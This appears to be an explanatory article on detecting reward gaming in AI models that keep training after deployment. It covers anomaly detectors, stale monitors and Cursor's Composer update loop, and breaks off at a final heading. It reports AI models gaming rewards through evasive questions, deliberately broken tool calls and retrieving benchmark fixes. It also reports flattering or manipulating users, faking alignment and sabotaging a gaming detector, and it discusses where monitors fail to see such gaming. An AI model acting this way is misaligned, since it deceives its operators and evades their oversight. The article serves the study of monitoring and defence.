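# Detecting reward gaming in AI models that keep learning after deployment

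## What a detector compares against, and what continual updating takes away

Mechanistic anomaly detection monitors an AI model by examining how it produced an output, not just the output itself. The detector keeps a record of how the model works when it works as intended, and flags outputs produced differently. Researchers proposed it for cases where good and bad outputs look the same, such as reward gaming, where a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The method usually assumes that the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour) no longer change. Some commercial systems now keep training on their users' reactions, so their record of normal working goes out of date.

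### Reward gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving its purpose. It gives the example of a student who gets credit for homework by copying a classmate's answers. The mark is the measured reward, but its purpose is to encourage learning. A teacher who sees only the answer sheet has little evidence of copying, because copied answers can be identical to ones the student worked out.

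AI models can learn to game a reward through reinforcement learning, a form of training that adjusts the weights so that outputs which earned a high reward become more likely. The adjustment follows the reward as written, including its mistakes. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report a case from Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made to users' code. It could not be penalised for code it never wrote, so training pushed it towards asking a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. This gaming is hard to detect from any single question, because clarifying questions are often the right response to a vague request. The developers noticed it because they were tracking how often Composer edited code, and they changed the reward.

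### The diamond in the vault

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), written by Paul Christiano for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out mechanistic anomaly detection, which he worked on with Mark Xu. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has internally worked out about the world.

In one example, a model predicts what several cameras pointed at a diamond in a vault will show over the next hour. It predicts an undisturbed diamond, which the cameras could show either because the diamond stays where it is or because someone tampers with them. Christiano's proposal starts with a set of situations in which nobody tampered, so the diamond on camera always came from a diamond in the vault. On that set, one looks for a mechanistic explanation, which uses the model's weights and inputs to explain why it keeps predicting such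 a specific pattern of pixels. If the model simulates physics, the explanation might involve light reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that stays put from one frame to the next.

When a new input arrives and the model again predicts a diamond, the detector tests whether the old explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a robber has swapped the stone for a fake between two frames, the diamond's atoms did not stay in place, so the explanation fails. The detector then raises a flag, even though every pixel looks as expected.

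The abstract version of the problem starts with a function *f* that runs the model on an input and returns one number about the output, such as how likely the diamond is to appear safe. On a training set *D*, *f*(*x*) varies around its mean E[*f*]. Given a new input *x*\*, the problem is to determine how much of the deviation *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the reasons that make *f* vary on *D*, and how much comes from something new.

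Suppose *f* averages 0.90 on *D*, where it varies because some vaults have better locks and some attract more robbers. On the new input, *f* is 0.98. If a better lock accounts for 0.07 of the extra 0.08, the prediction looks normal. If locks and robbers account for none of it, something that played no part on *D* caused the increase, and a person should review the input. For reward gaming, *f* could be the reward that the model's output is expected to receive.

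Mechanistic anomaly detection differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for odd inputs or outputs. In an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Xu starts with a factory that cannot define a bad widget but knows that its average widget is good. The factory measures each widget and sets aside any that lie several standard deviations from the average. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead measures the reasoning behind an output. If a model that learned to add meets larger numbers than it has ever seen but adds them by the same procedure, it is behaving normally in the relevant sense. The model can also behave anomalously on an ordinary input. Requests to fix a function are routine in Composer's traffic, but a question that Composer asks in response to avoid a penalty would still be an anomaly if the questions in *D* all came from real ambiguity.

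A detector that compares reasons needs only a set of cases in which the model did well for the right reasons. This appeals to someone who suspects gaming because it does not require an independent measure of real value. If the operator of a coding assistant had such a measure, they could detect gaming by comparing it with the reward. Operators mostly have proxies, such as whether an edit survives in the codebase or whether the user complains. Xu describes to Filan an extreme version of the problem, in which an AI has corrupted every sensor and no reading would reveal the harm.

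Jackson and colleagues are less worried about proxies. They argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated benchmark, and that each attempted hack amounts to a bug report. Their argument depends on the reward truly capturing what users want, which it did not do in the case of the clarifying questions.

### From the idea to a working detector

The theory behind the proposal is unfinished. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at ARC writes that a working version would solve reward hacking (another name for gaming), but that nobody has yet stated the idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC has mostly set the topic aside while it tries to explain why models perform well. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who has since come back to lead the organisation, estimates that it has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes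 human researchers.

Practical detectors get by with a statistical stand-in for "the same reason". Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, start from a model's finished weights and a trusted set, a collection of examples on which the model behaves normally. The trusted set defines "normal" for everything that follows. Their detector then does roughly this:

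1. It draws many slightly altered copies of the weights, all close to the originals.
2. For each copy, it records the loss (a measure of error) on every trusted example.
3. It records the loss on the new input too, treating the original model's own answer as the correct one, because no true label is available.
4. It computes how closely the new input's losses rise and fall with those of the trusted examples, and by default averages the correlations into one score.

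If the model uses the same internal mechanisms for two examples, their losses should rise together when the weights change. If a new input's losses don't correlate with those of any example in the trusted set, the model probably used different mechanisms to process it, so the detector flags it.

Keenan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.98 or better on language models across several types of backdoor. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Researchers test on backdoors because they cannot reliably obtain models that reason deceptively spontaneously, and because whoever planted the backdoor knows exactly which outputs it produced.

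That result is good, but it concerns planted backdoors in models whose weights stay fixed during the test, and it may not carry over to gaming. The paper's theoretical argument assumes a stealthy mechanism, one that must leave normal performance unchanged and so has to lie in directions of weight space along which the loss on trusted examples barely changes. This is true of a planted backdoor but may not be true of gaming that reward has encouraged across ordinary traffic. If the trusted set already contains some gamed examples, the loss on that set also depends on the gaming mechanism.

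So the method has a known gap. Whatever is in *D* counts as normal, and gaming that is present in *D* counts as normal along with the rest. Xu is open about this with Filan: he wants to assume a clean set in which the AI never does anything bad, and he allows that one could dispute the assumption. ARC's proposal relaxes it a little, tolerating bad reasons in *D* up to a small known limit. An experimenter with a planted backdoor can meet the requirement by leaving the trigger out. The operator of a live product has to find the gamed examples first, and finding them was the job of the detector. (There is an opposite worry, that a detector will flag a useful new solution as readily as a dishonest one.)

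### Models that change while people use them

Most large language models have been trained, frozen, evaluated and then deployed, a sequence described in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Developers do replace these models, but between replacements users and evaluators deal with a fixed model. In continual learning, a model instead keeps updating its behaviour as new observations come in, without being retrained from scratch. The main technical difficulty is doing this without overwriting what the model already knew, including its safety training, which is stored in the same weights as everything else.

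Online reinforcement learning is one form of continual learning. The model acts and receives rewards, and training on those rewards changes how it acts next. In the systems discussed here, the rewards come from live users. Jackson and colleagues describe how this works at Cursor. The company serves a checkpoint (one saved version of the weights), turns users' responses into rewards, computes new weights, tests them, and serves the result as the next checkpoint. This live update loop takes about five hours.

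In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was still some way off. It had in mind a model with no fixed versions. Composer's loop is more modest, because each checkpoint stays fixed while it is in service. Developers can therefore fit a detector to each checkpoint, although it may be in service for only a few hours.

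Learning in this sense is separate from memory. When a chatbot recalls a user's name or looks something up in an uploaded file, it receives extra text along with the question, but its weights don't change. An operator can delete a retrieved document that causes trouble, but no one has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern that training has put into the weights.

Whether a model learns through its inputs or its weights also matters for detection. New memories or documents change what the model reads and can change what it does, but they leave its weights unchanged, so a detector's measurements of the model's internals keep their meaning. Updating the weights changes the computation that the detector measures, so those measurements may no longer mean the same thing. A product may do both at once, and an operator who knows only that "the system learns from users" can't tell whether the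 detector's measurements are at risk.

### Two losses

Continual updating takes two things away from a detector. Each loss needs a different fix, and it is easy to assume that fixing one also fixes the other.

**Probe readings can become unreliable.** Many monitors are probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to an output. A simple probe measures how far the activations point in a direction that was associated with, say, harmful requests when an engineer fitted the probe. Further training can change that direction. Suppose harmful requests used to produce a reading of 1.0 and the monitor raises an alarm at 0.8. If training rotates the direction by about 53 degrees, the same requests produce a reading of only 0.6 and no longer trigger the alarm, even though the model may represent harm as clearly as ever.

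This is called monitor staleness, and researchers have begun to measure it. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tests it by fitting probes to a base model, freezing them, and running them on updated versions of the same model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as stale when its AUROC on the same prompts falls by at least 0.05 after a change to the model. These experiments use one-off changes, such as a single round of fine-tuning or a compressed copy of the weights. They show that the problem is real, but not how fast it builds up when a live loop applies many updates in a row.

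The detector in Keenan and colleagues has no frozen probe, but continual updating is still a problem for it. It takes its samples around one particular set of weights, so its scores describe only that checkpoint.

**The behaviour that counts as normal can shift** even if the measurements stay perfect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative offers a thought experiment about a coding assistant that sometimes refuses requests. Users push back, most of them for legitimate reasons, and training on user satisfaction gradually teaches the model to comply when they do. Over thousands of conversations the threshold for refusing shifts, with no attacker involved. If the detector's baseline (whatever it currently compares the model with) comes from recent traffic, the baseline shifts too, and the detector flags nothing unusual. Gaming can enter the baseline in the same way, because gamed outputs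 earn reward and training makes rewarded outputs more common.

Continual updating also weakens one of the few quantitative arguments for the method. Xu argued to Filan that if a mechanism never appears in a million clean samples, it probably occurs not much more often than once in a million, so a detector can reasonably flag everything new. This requires all the samples to come from the same distribution, as Xu said explicitly. When a model keeps learning after deployment, both the requests and the way it handles them drift, so a million samples from January don't limit how often a new mechanism occurs in March.

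An imaginary coding assistant that picks up Composer's old habit shows how the two losses differ. In January its operator checks 1,000 exchanges by hand, confirms that every clarifying question addressed a real ambiguity, and fits a detector to the January checkpoint. By March the update loop has produced a few hundred new checkpoints, and the assistant asks a third of its questions to avoid work.

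An operator worried that the detector is stale would naturally refit it on last week's traffic. The refitted detector reads the March weights correctly, but its baseline for normal behavior now comes from a week in which a third of the questions were dodges, so it doesn't flag them. Its AUROC may still look excellent if the labels used to compute it come from the same week and count the dodges as good.

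An operator can keep the January detector unchanged so that no dodge becomes part of its definition of normal. But the detector would then apply January's measurements to March's weights, so it may miss the dodges or flag half the traffic.

Running the 1,000 January requests through the March checkpoint and refitting the detector on the results would give current readings, but someone would need to check the March model's answers first. A person vetted only how the January model handled those requests. The March model may dodge some of them, and without a new check, those dodges would enter the trusted set.

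## Finding out what updates, how often, and how gaming gets in

An operator choosing between January's detector and one refitted in March needs to know how the model changed in between, mainly which weights the live update loop changes, what signal it trains them on, how often it releases a new checkpoint, and what test a checkpoint has to pass before release. The weights and the release interval affect how quickly a detector's readings become outdated. The signal determines what forms gaming can take, because a model can only game a reward that someone computes. A weak test lets a checkpoint that games its reward reach users, whose reactions then train the next one.

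Cursor has published most of these facts for Composer, which makes it the most complete public case. Cursor is the only source for them.

### Composer's loop

Coding models usually learn in simulated programming environments. Jackson and colleagues think these environments reproduce the computer well but the person using it less well, because people are much harder to simulate. Training on real sessions avoids having to simulate the user. Cursor first did this with Tab, its code-completion model, and then with Composer.

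Each cycle starts in the client, the program on the user's machine, which records what people do with the model's output. Cursor's pipelines collect billions of tokens (words and fragments of words) from sessions with the current checkpoint and convert them into rewards. The training code uses those rewards to compute an adjustment to all of the model's weights, so a detector can't rely on any layer staying fixed. Cursor then runs the updated model on its evaluation suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from its engineers' coding sessions, and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. At its fastest, the loop releases almost five checkpoints a day.

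The pace has a statistical reason. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, write the objective for Tab as

J(θ) = E[R(s, a)]

where θ stands for the weights, s for the situation in the user's code, a for the model's suggestion and R for the reward. The average runs over suggestions that the model with weights θ makes itself. Once the weights change, yesterday's suggestions come from a different model and give a skewed estimate of how to improve this one. Cursor therefore trains each checkpoint on data that the same checkpoint produced, or very nearly. Jackson and colleagues add that older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. (A slower loop could satisfy the same requirement by serving each checkpoint for a week and training on that week's data. It would just improve in fewer steps.) The formula also shows where gaming gets in: what users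 want affects training only through R.

Cursor measured the results on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which serve different versions to comparable groups of users. Agent edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes, margins of error or absolute rates.

The first of these measures, the share of edits that users keep, can rise even if no edit improves. Suppose 80 of every 100 requests are routine and 20 are risky, and users keep 90% of Composer's edits on the routine requests and 40% on the risky ones. Overall, they keep 80 edits out of 100. If Composer starts answering every risky request with a question instead of an edit, users keep 72 edits out of 80, and the rate rises to 90%. Nothing suggests that Cursor's 2.28% came about this way, but an operator who sees the rate rise should check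 how many edits the model attempted.

### How Composer gamed its reward

One episode involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the negative reward for failing.

Training can encourage a behaviour that the training data left out, because the probabilities of a model's possible outputs add up to one. Suppose that on some hard task Composer makes a valid attempt 95% of the time and a broken call 5% of the time. Most valid attempts fail, so training makes them less likely. Some of the probability they lose goes to broken calls, which training never penalises because they aren't in the data. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't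 explain how they noticed the problem.

In the other episode, Composer habitually asked questions to avoid risky edits. Because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely Composer edited. Jackson and colleagues write that editing rates fall sharply if nobody intervenes.

A rule that counts malformed calls in the raw logs could have caught the first trick without access to the model's internals. A detector that reads only the training examples would have missed it, because the pipeline had already removed the evidence. An inventory should therefore list every filter between the user and the reward, and the detector should read traffic before it reaches the first filter. Cursor noticed the evasive questions by counting edits, but this method is less informative because it can show that the model as a whole is editing less, but not which questions are evasive.

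### What Cursor has published since

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes reinforcement learning in environments that emulate real Cursor sessions. The model developed odd habits during this training, such as leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments or using the terminal for everything, and the team added rewards to discourage them as they arose. An inventory needs to include the dates of such changes to the rewards, since each one alters what the model can gain by gaming.

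The team also tests behaviours that CursorBench might miss. One evaluation checks that the model leaves code alone when a user has only asked a question. A model that had learned to avoid edits would presumably do well on it, so a release test can give a high score to the habit an operator is trying to detect. Another evaluation covers ambiguous prompts and might be more likely to catch a model asking unnecessary questions.

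Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports more inventive gaming, this time on synthetic tasks. Cursor removed a feature from a codebase and trained the model to rebuild it. In one case the model worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover type-checking cache. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor found these cases with "agentic monitoring tools". The announcement doesn't mention real-time reinforcement learning.

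Gaming also inflates benchmark scores. Cursor built an agent to audit runs on SWE-bench Pro, a public set of software problems, and found that in 63% of the problems Claude Opus 4.8 solved, the model had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. When the company sealed the version history and restricted internet access, Composer 2.5's score fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of that drop may come from losing legitimate help online. Still, anyone who uses a benchmark like this to decide whether to release a model should run it in a sealed environment.

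SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and the product became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). As part of the rebranding, the company rewrote the interface in which users manage their coding agents. It is unclear whether the five-hour loop survived. If it did, the rewrite matters because the loop starts with what the client records, so a new client can change the reward even if nobody edits the reward code.

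### A fixed object, but not for long

Composer is a series of frozen checkpoints, so an engineer could fit a detector to any of them but would have little time to validate it. Checking 1,000 exchanges by hand at two minutes each takes about 33 hours. In that time, the loop at full speed releases six or seven new checkpoints. By the end of a two-week evaluation, the tested model would be 67 checkpoints behind the latest one.

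Automated review speeds up reading, but it can't shorten the wait for outcomes. Checking whether an edit is still in the codebase after a week takes a week, and by then there have been more than 30 new checkpoints. This delay is a problem for detecting gaming, because slow outcomes are often harder to fake than immediate ones. Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs and users return only every few hours. They are also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, each of which would need its own reference.

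Successive checkpoints may be very similar. In the training run for Composer 2, a model with about a trillion parameters, the difference between one set of weights and the next compressed to a few gigabytes, because reinforcement learning made only small changes. But a small change in weights can change some behaviour a lot, and many small declines can add up.

Only a model that updates at every interaction, like the coding assistant that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines, has no fixed version to examine. A detector fitted to such a model would be out of date after one exchange.

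A model's weights can also change partway through a task, which operators could easily overlook. While training Composer 2, Cursor loaded new weights during long tasks, so the beginning and end of an output could come from different versions of the model. If a live product swapped weights in the same way, its operators would need logs of which version produced each part of an output to choose the right baseline.

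### Other systems that learn from use

In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a matching algorithm that learns from the outcomes of its own matches. Behdin and colleagues call it the first documented case in ridesharing. They also describe Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Both systems learn from live users or customers. Several research systems have similar descriptions but do not learn this way, and their names do little to distinguish them.

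Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, classified the messages in more than a million logged ChatGPT conversations. About 27% were new attempts at a request with feedback attached, while only 1.25% expressed praise. The researchers had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters revise its unsatisfactory answers using such feedback, then trained it to prefer the revisions. Filtering for quality was essential because the feedback was noisy. The resulting model was frozen, so it did not keep learning from users.

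*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for updating a model in rounds. Each round extracts general lessons from the model's past interactions and trains them into its weights. The improved model then gathers more experience for the next round. The paper tests the method on text-based games.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a continually learning model that a company could plug into its product. The system trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model that otherwise stays fixed, and loads each new version while the agent is in use. The researchers tested it on 100 scenarios in which another model attempted to talk Qwen3-8B, a small open model, out of following its instructions. Qwen3-8B resisted 27.2% of the time before training and 75.2% afterwards with the best algorithm. When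 given past examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, it resisted only 24.1% of the time.

| System | What changes | Signal | Interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer, in Jackson and colleagues | All weights | Users' responses to its work | As little as 5 hours | Commercial product |
| Tab, in Behdin and colleagues | Model weights | Users' responses to suggestions | 1.5–2 hours | Commercial product |
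| Lyft matching, in Behdin and colleagues | Value estimates | Outcomes of matches | Real time | Commercial product |
| CLaaS, in Fallah and colleagues | Adapter | Score from an automatic verifier | During use | Prototype |
| Experiential learning, in Ye and colleagues | Model weights | Lessons from past interactions | Rounds | Tested on text games |
| User conversations, in Jin and colleagues | Model weights | Follow-up messages and a reward model | One training run on logs | Research |

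A customer connects to CLaaS with one line of code, so the team in charge of monitoring may not know that the weights are changing. The published algorithm does not test an update before releasing it. Training examples can remain in use for up to 50 updates, so together they reflect the behaviour of many versions of the model. However, the original model is still there under the adapter, so an operator can run the same input with and without the adapter to see what the learning has changed.

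The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's January 2026 description still seemed to fit frontier models late in the year, although the public evidence is thin. Cursor presents Grok 4.7, which it trained jointly with SpaceXAI, as a numbered release with a larger base model and a longer reinforcement learning run than Grok 4.6. Such models do learn from user behaviour, but in bulk. According to Cursor, the training data for Grok 4.5 included trillions of tokens that capture how users interact with code and software tools. That data shapes a model before release, rather than changing its weights afterwards.

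### Do users expose gaming or reward it?

The two episodes Jackson and colleagues describe give little support to their claim that gaming is harder to get away with when real people depend on the results. They credit monitoring with catching the evasive questions, and they don't say that users found the broken calls. Users who hit a broken call may well have been annoyed, but the pipeline had discarded the example, so their annoyance couldn't affect the reward.

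OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is stronger evidence against the claim, because users rewarded the problem behaviour. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update that made the model in ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began rolling the update back on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

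OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it released the model because the evaluations and A/B tests were positive. Consistent with Cursor's argument, users exposed the problem within days, but they did so by complaining in public, after the ratings and A/B tests had favoured the model. Training only on the ratings would have made the model flatter users more.

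In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models with reinforcement learning on the approval of simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Filtering the training data with another model as judge helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

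The 2% result makes it risky to assemble a trusted set by random sampling. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about 20 with susceptible users, and the other 980 would be fine. A reviewer who read 50 of them would have roughly a one in three chance of seeing no susceptible user.

Those users were simulated, but experiments with people suggest a similar pattern. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and placed more trust in the model that gave them. El and Zou (2025) used simulated audiences in *Moloch's Bargain*, where they trained models to win sales, votes and social media engagement. A 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing.

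The evidence is mixed on whether programmers are harder to fool than people who want reassurance, even though code has to run. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, then asked people to judge under time pressure whether the answers were correct. On programming problems, training raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 18.3% without making the models better at the task. The researchers also tried a type of probe that detects planted deception, but it did not generalize to this learned kind. This matters for mechanistic anomaly detection because its best scores also come from planted backdoors.

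Cursor's signals are probably better than a thumbs-up button. An edit that survives in a codebase has passed some test of usefulness, and a developer who returns to broken code has reason to complain. These signals therefore work best for failures that users notice and the pipeline counts. They offer little protection when users like the gamed output or can't tell that it is wrong.

### How learned gaming generalises

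Gaming is harder to tolerate if it spreads beyond the tasks where training produced it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether it does. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to game coding tasks, then trained it in environments from Anthropic's production training where such tricks worked. One trick was to exit the program with a success code before any test could fail.

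The model learned the tricks, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, its scores on tests for much worse behaviour also rose. It cooperated with malicious actors in test scenarios and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a classifier to detect reward gaming, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks, where a model acts through tools. An operator who tested each new checkpoint only in conversation would have missed this misbehaviour.

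More varied safety training helped, and so did preventing the gaming in the first place. Surprisingly, it also helped to tell the model during training that gaming was acceptable. The model still gamed almost every task, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The researchers think it no longer associated gaming with being a bad actor. Telling a model not to game, however, may do little to reduce gaming. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) reproduces a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The model tested gamed a task 80% of the time under the original prompt and 70% of the time when "Please do not reward hack" was added. Asking it to use only the methods the task's designer intended raised the figure to 95%.

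Anthropic's researchers supplied the knowledge of the tricks and chose environments they knew to be vulnerable rather than studying a live update loop, so their results don't show how often gaming of edit rates or thumbs-up ratings would spread in this way. The results are still a reason to test behaviour far from where the gaming appeared. If Composer's evasive questions had generalised, a detector that monitored only clarifying questions would have caught only part of the change.

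### The case for letting deployed models learn

Behdin and colleagues argue that in many settings there is no good alternative to deploying a continual learner, despite these risks. The real world is too complex for a limited model to represent fully, so any fixed policy leaves room for improvement. The world also keeps changing. Users' tastes shift in response to the model, new software libraries appear, companies revise their goals, and situations come up that training never covered. If a reward signal is still available after deployment, the best model never stops learning from it. Few products are like checkers, where a program can safely stop learning once it has solved the game.

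Supporters of continual learning argue that without it, performance follows a saw-tooth pattern as a fixed model gets worse until somebody notices and retrains it. They cite Lyft, whose system brought in over $30 million of additional revenue a year, and Tab, which showed 21% fewer suggestions after online training while users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before with fewer interruptions, which looks like a real benefit. But a model can produce much the same statistics whether it holds back doubtful suggestions to avoid interrupting users or risky edits to protect its reward.

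Another argument for live learning is that it trains the model under more realistic conditions. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor explains that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the two. Training on real sessions closes that gap. This difference in behavior is also a reason to doubt any release test run in simulation.

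The main safety objection is that people can test a fixed model thoroughly and catalogue its failures before deployment, but a model that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did when tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that continual testing doesn't fully solve this, because the tests can become part of what the model learns from. The model may then learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe. Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed models aren't safe either, because they degrade as the world changes or depend on people to step in. They add that a learning model could adapt to new safety rules without retraining from scratch.

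This reply shows that freezing a model has costs, but not that learning is safer. A frozen coding model that doesn't know a new library makes mistakes that users can see, while a model that has learned to game its reward appears to its operator to be improving. Behdin and colleagues limit their position to settings where the reward signal "can be trusted", and list click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates as examples of reliable feedback. GPT-4o's thumbs-up ratings are a similar kind of feedback.

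Much of their practical advice would still help a detector's operator. They recommend monitoring for drift, keeping a fallback model ready, and alternating between versions in production to measure the effect of a change. Lyft ran extensive alternating experiments before its global launch, and its engineers conceded that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". But their recommendation to treat checkpoints as evolving instead of as versioned artefacts would cause trouble. An operator who doesn't keep the old versions can't rerun January's requests on January's model, and so can't tell whether the detector or the model has changed.

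## Choosing what to compare the current model with

An operator could compare the current model with an older version of itself, with a set of examples, or with a description of how part of it should work. In practice, these options take six forms, each of which misses some kind of gaming.

The coding assistant shows the differences. By March, it was asking a third of its questions to avoid risky edits. Suppose the live loop released 300 checkpoints between January and March, and the share of such questions grew evenly from zero. Each checkpoint would have raised that share by about 0.11 percentage points.

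### Older versions of the model

The operator can keep the first validated checkpoint, say from January, and run it beside the current model from March. If both are asked to change a payments table, and January's model makes the edit while March's model asks a question, a reviewer looks at the difference. This comparison treats whatever January's model would have done as normal, including any gaming it had learned by then. Running a second model costs money, but the operator can limit that by sending it 1% of traffic.

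The comparison works best on the first response. After that the conversations diverge, because the user's next message answers a question that was not in the January model's response. Because the comparison covers only outputs, it can show that the current model's response is a question where the January model's was an edit, but the reviewer has to work out why.

Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one takes less work, since the release process already has both. This catches sudden changes, such as a bug in the reward code that doubles the number of questions overnight. It would almost certainly miss the dodging, which is an example of creep. Creep is a large total decline made up of small steps that each pass a comparison with the step before. When a tenth of the questions are dodges, distinguishing a rise of a ninth of a percentage point between checkpoints from chance would take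 roughly 600,000 correctly labelled questions from each.

### Sets of examples

A rolling window compares current traffic with recent traffic, such as the last seven days. It needs no labels and adapts by itself to new libraries and new skills, but it adapts just as easily to gaming. When the dodging starts, the window contains almost none of it, so a good detector might flag the first cases. By March, about 31% of the questions in the window are dodges, against 33% in current traffic, so the detector has little to flag. Alarms become rarer as the problem grows, and an operator watching the alarm rate could easily conclude that the model had improved.

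The alarm threshold can also introduce a rolling window. Keenan and colleagues suggest either setting the threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate on the trusted set, such as 5%, or adapting it to the running statistics of incoming scores. The adaptive version is risky for a model that keeps learning, because if dodges make a growing share of traffic look unusual, the threshold adjusts to them even though the trusted set hasn't changed.

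A fixed set of trusted inputs avoids this if the operator runs it through the current weights and keeps basing the threshold on it. Each new checkpoint answers January's 1,000 requests, and someone rechecks the answers and removes any dodges before refitting the detector. The remaining honest answers serve as the baseline, so dodges in live traffic should stand out. Any gaming that the recheck misses becomes part of that baseline.

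The removed answers are worth keeping because, as Keenan and colleagues point out, a defender who has collected bad examples can penalise any output that resembles them. Their method takes more compute than one that reads activations, which typically needs a single pass through the model for each input. They suggest first using a monitor that takes little compute, set to a low threshold, and sending only what it flags to the more compute-intensive detector.

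The operator can also build the trusted set from recent episodes verified by evidence other than the reward. For instance, an engineer might read a request and confirm that the assistant's question was necessary. This set can include examples of skills the model has learned since January, but it takes the most labour to build, becomes available late, and misses any gaming that the outside evidence doesn't reveal.

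A less obvious problem is that the way episodes are verified can bias the trusted set. Edits are easier to check than questions because they can be tested. If the operator verifies episodes by running tests, the trusted set may contain no questions, and the detector will then flag honest questions along with evasive ones.

### A mechanism that should persist

The last option is to compare the model with a written description of how it should produce some behaviour. For example, the description might be that the assistant asks clarifying questions because the request is ambiguous. A question asked as a dodge has a different cause, the risk of making a bad edit, so this reference could flag even the first such question.

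In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's research, Neyman (2023) proposes building such a description from features of the model's activations that causally explain its high reward on trusted inputs. The detector would then try to predict the reward on a new input from those features alone. Neyman prefers this to testing for outliers among the raw activations. An outlier test gives every direction equal weight, although some affect behaviour far more than others, and it may miss a reason for the high reward that depends on a combination of activations, such as the product of three.

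Someone has to find the mechanism first, and nobody has an automatic way to do that for a large model. Comparing the model with the description also can't reveal gaming that works through the described mechanism. Suppose training gradually leads the assistant to represent risky requests as ambiguous. That representation of ambiguity still causes every question, so the description still fits, but the assistant is avoiding risky edits.

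### The six references on one example

The entries below are reasoning about how each comparison works, not measurements. They assume a detector good enough to make use of its reference.

| Reference | Flags the dodging? | When | Gaming it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| First validated checkpoint | Yes, as edits that turned into questions | Once enough differences accumulate, and still in March | Anything learned before January |
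| Previous checkpoint | No | Only if the habit had jumped in one update | Creep |
| Rolling window of traffic | Briefly | In the first week or two | Habits older than the window |
| Fixed trusted inputs, current weights | Yes, if someone rechecks the answers | Early, and still in March | Gaming that passes the recheck |
| Verified recent episodes | Yes, if they include honest questions | After the first batch is verified | Gaming that fools the outside evidence |
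| Description of a mechanism | Yes, if the description is right | From the first dodges | Gaming that uses the same mechanism |

Judged on this example alone, the old references look best. They look much worse once the model learns something useful.

### When a new skill looks like gaming

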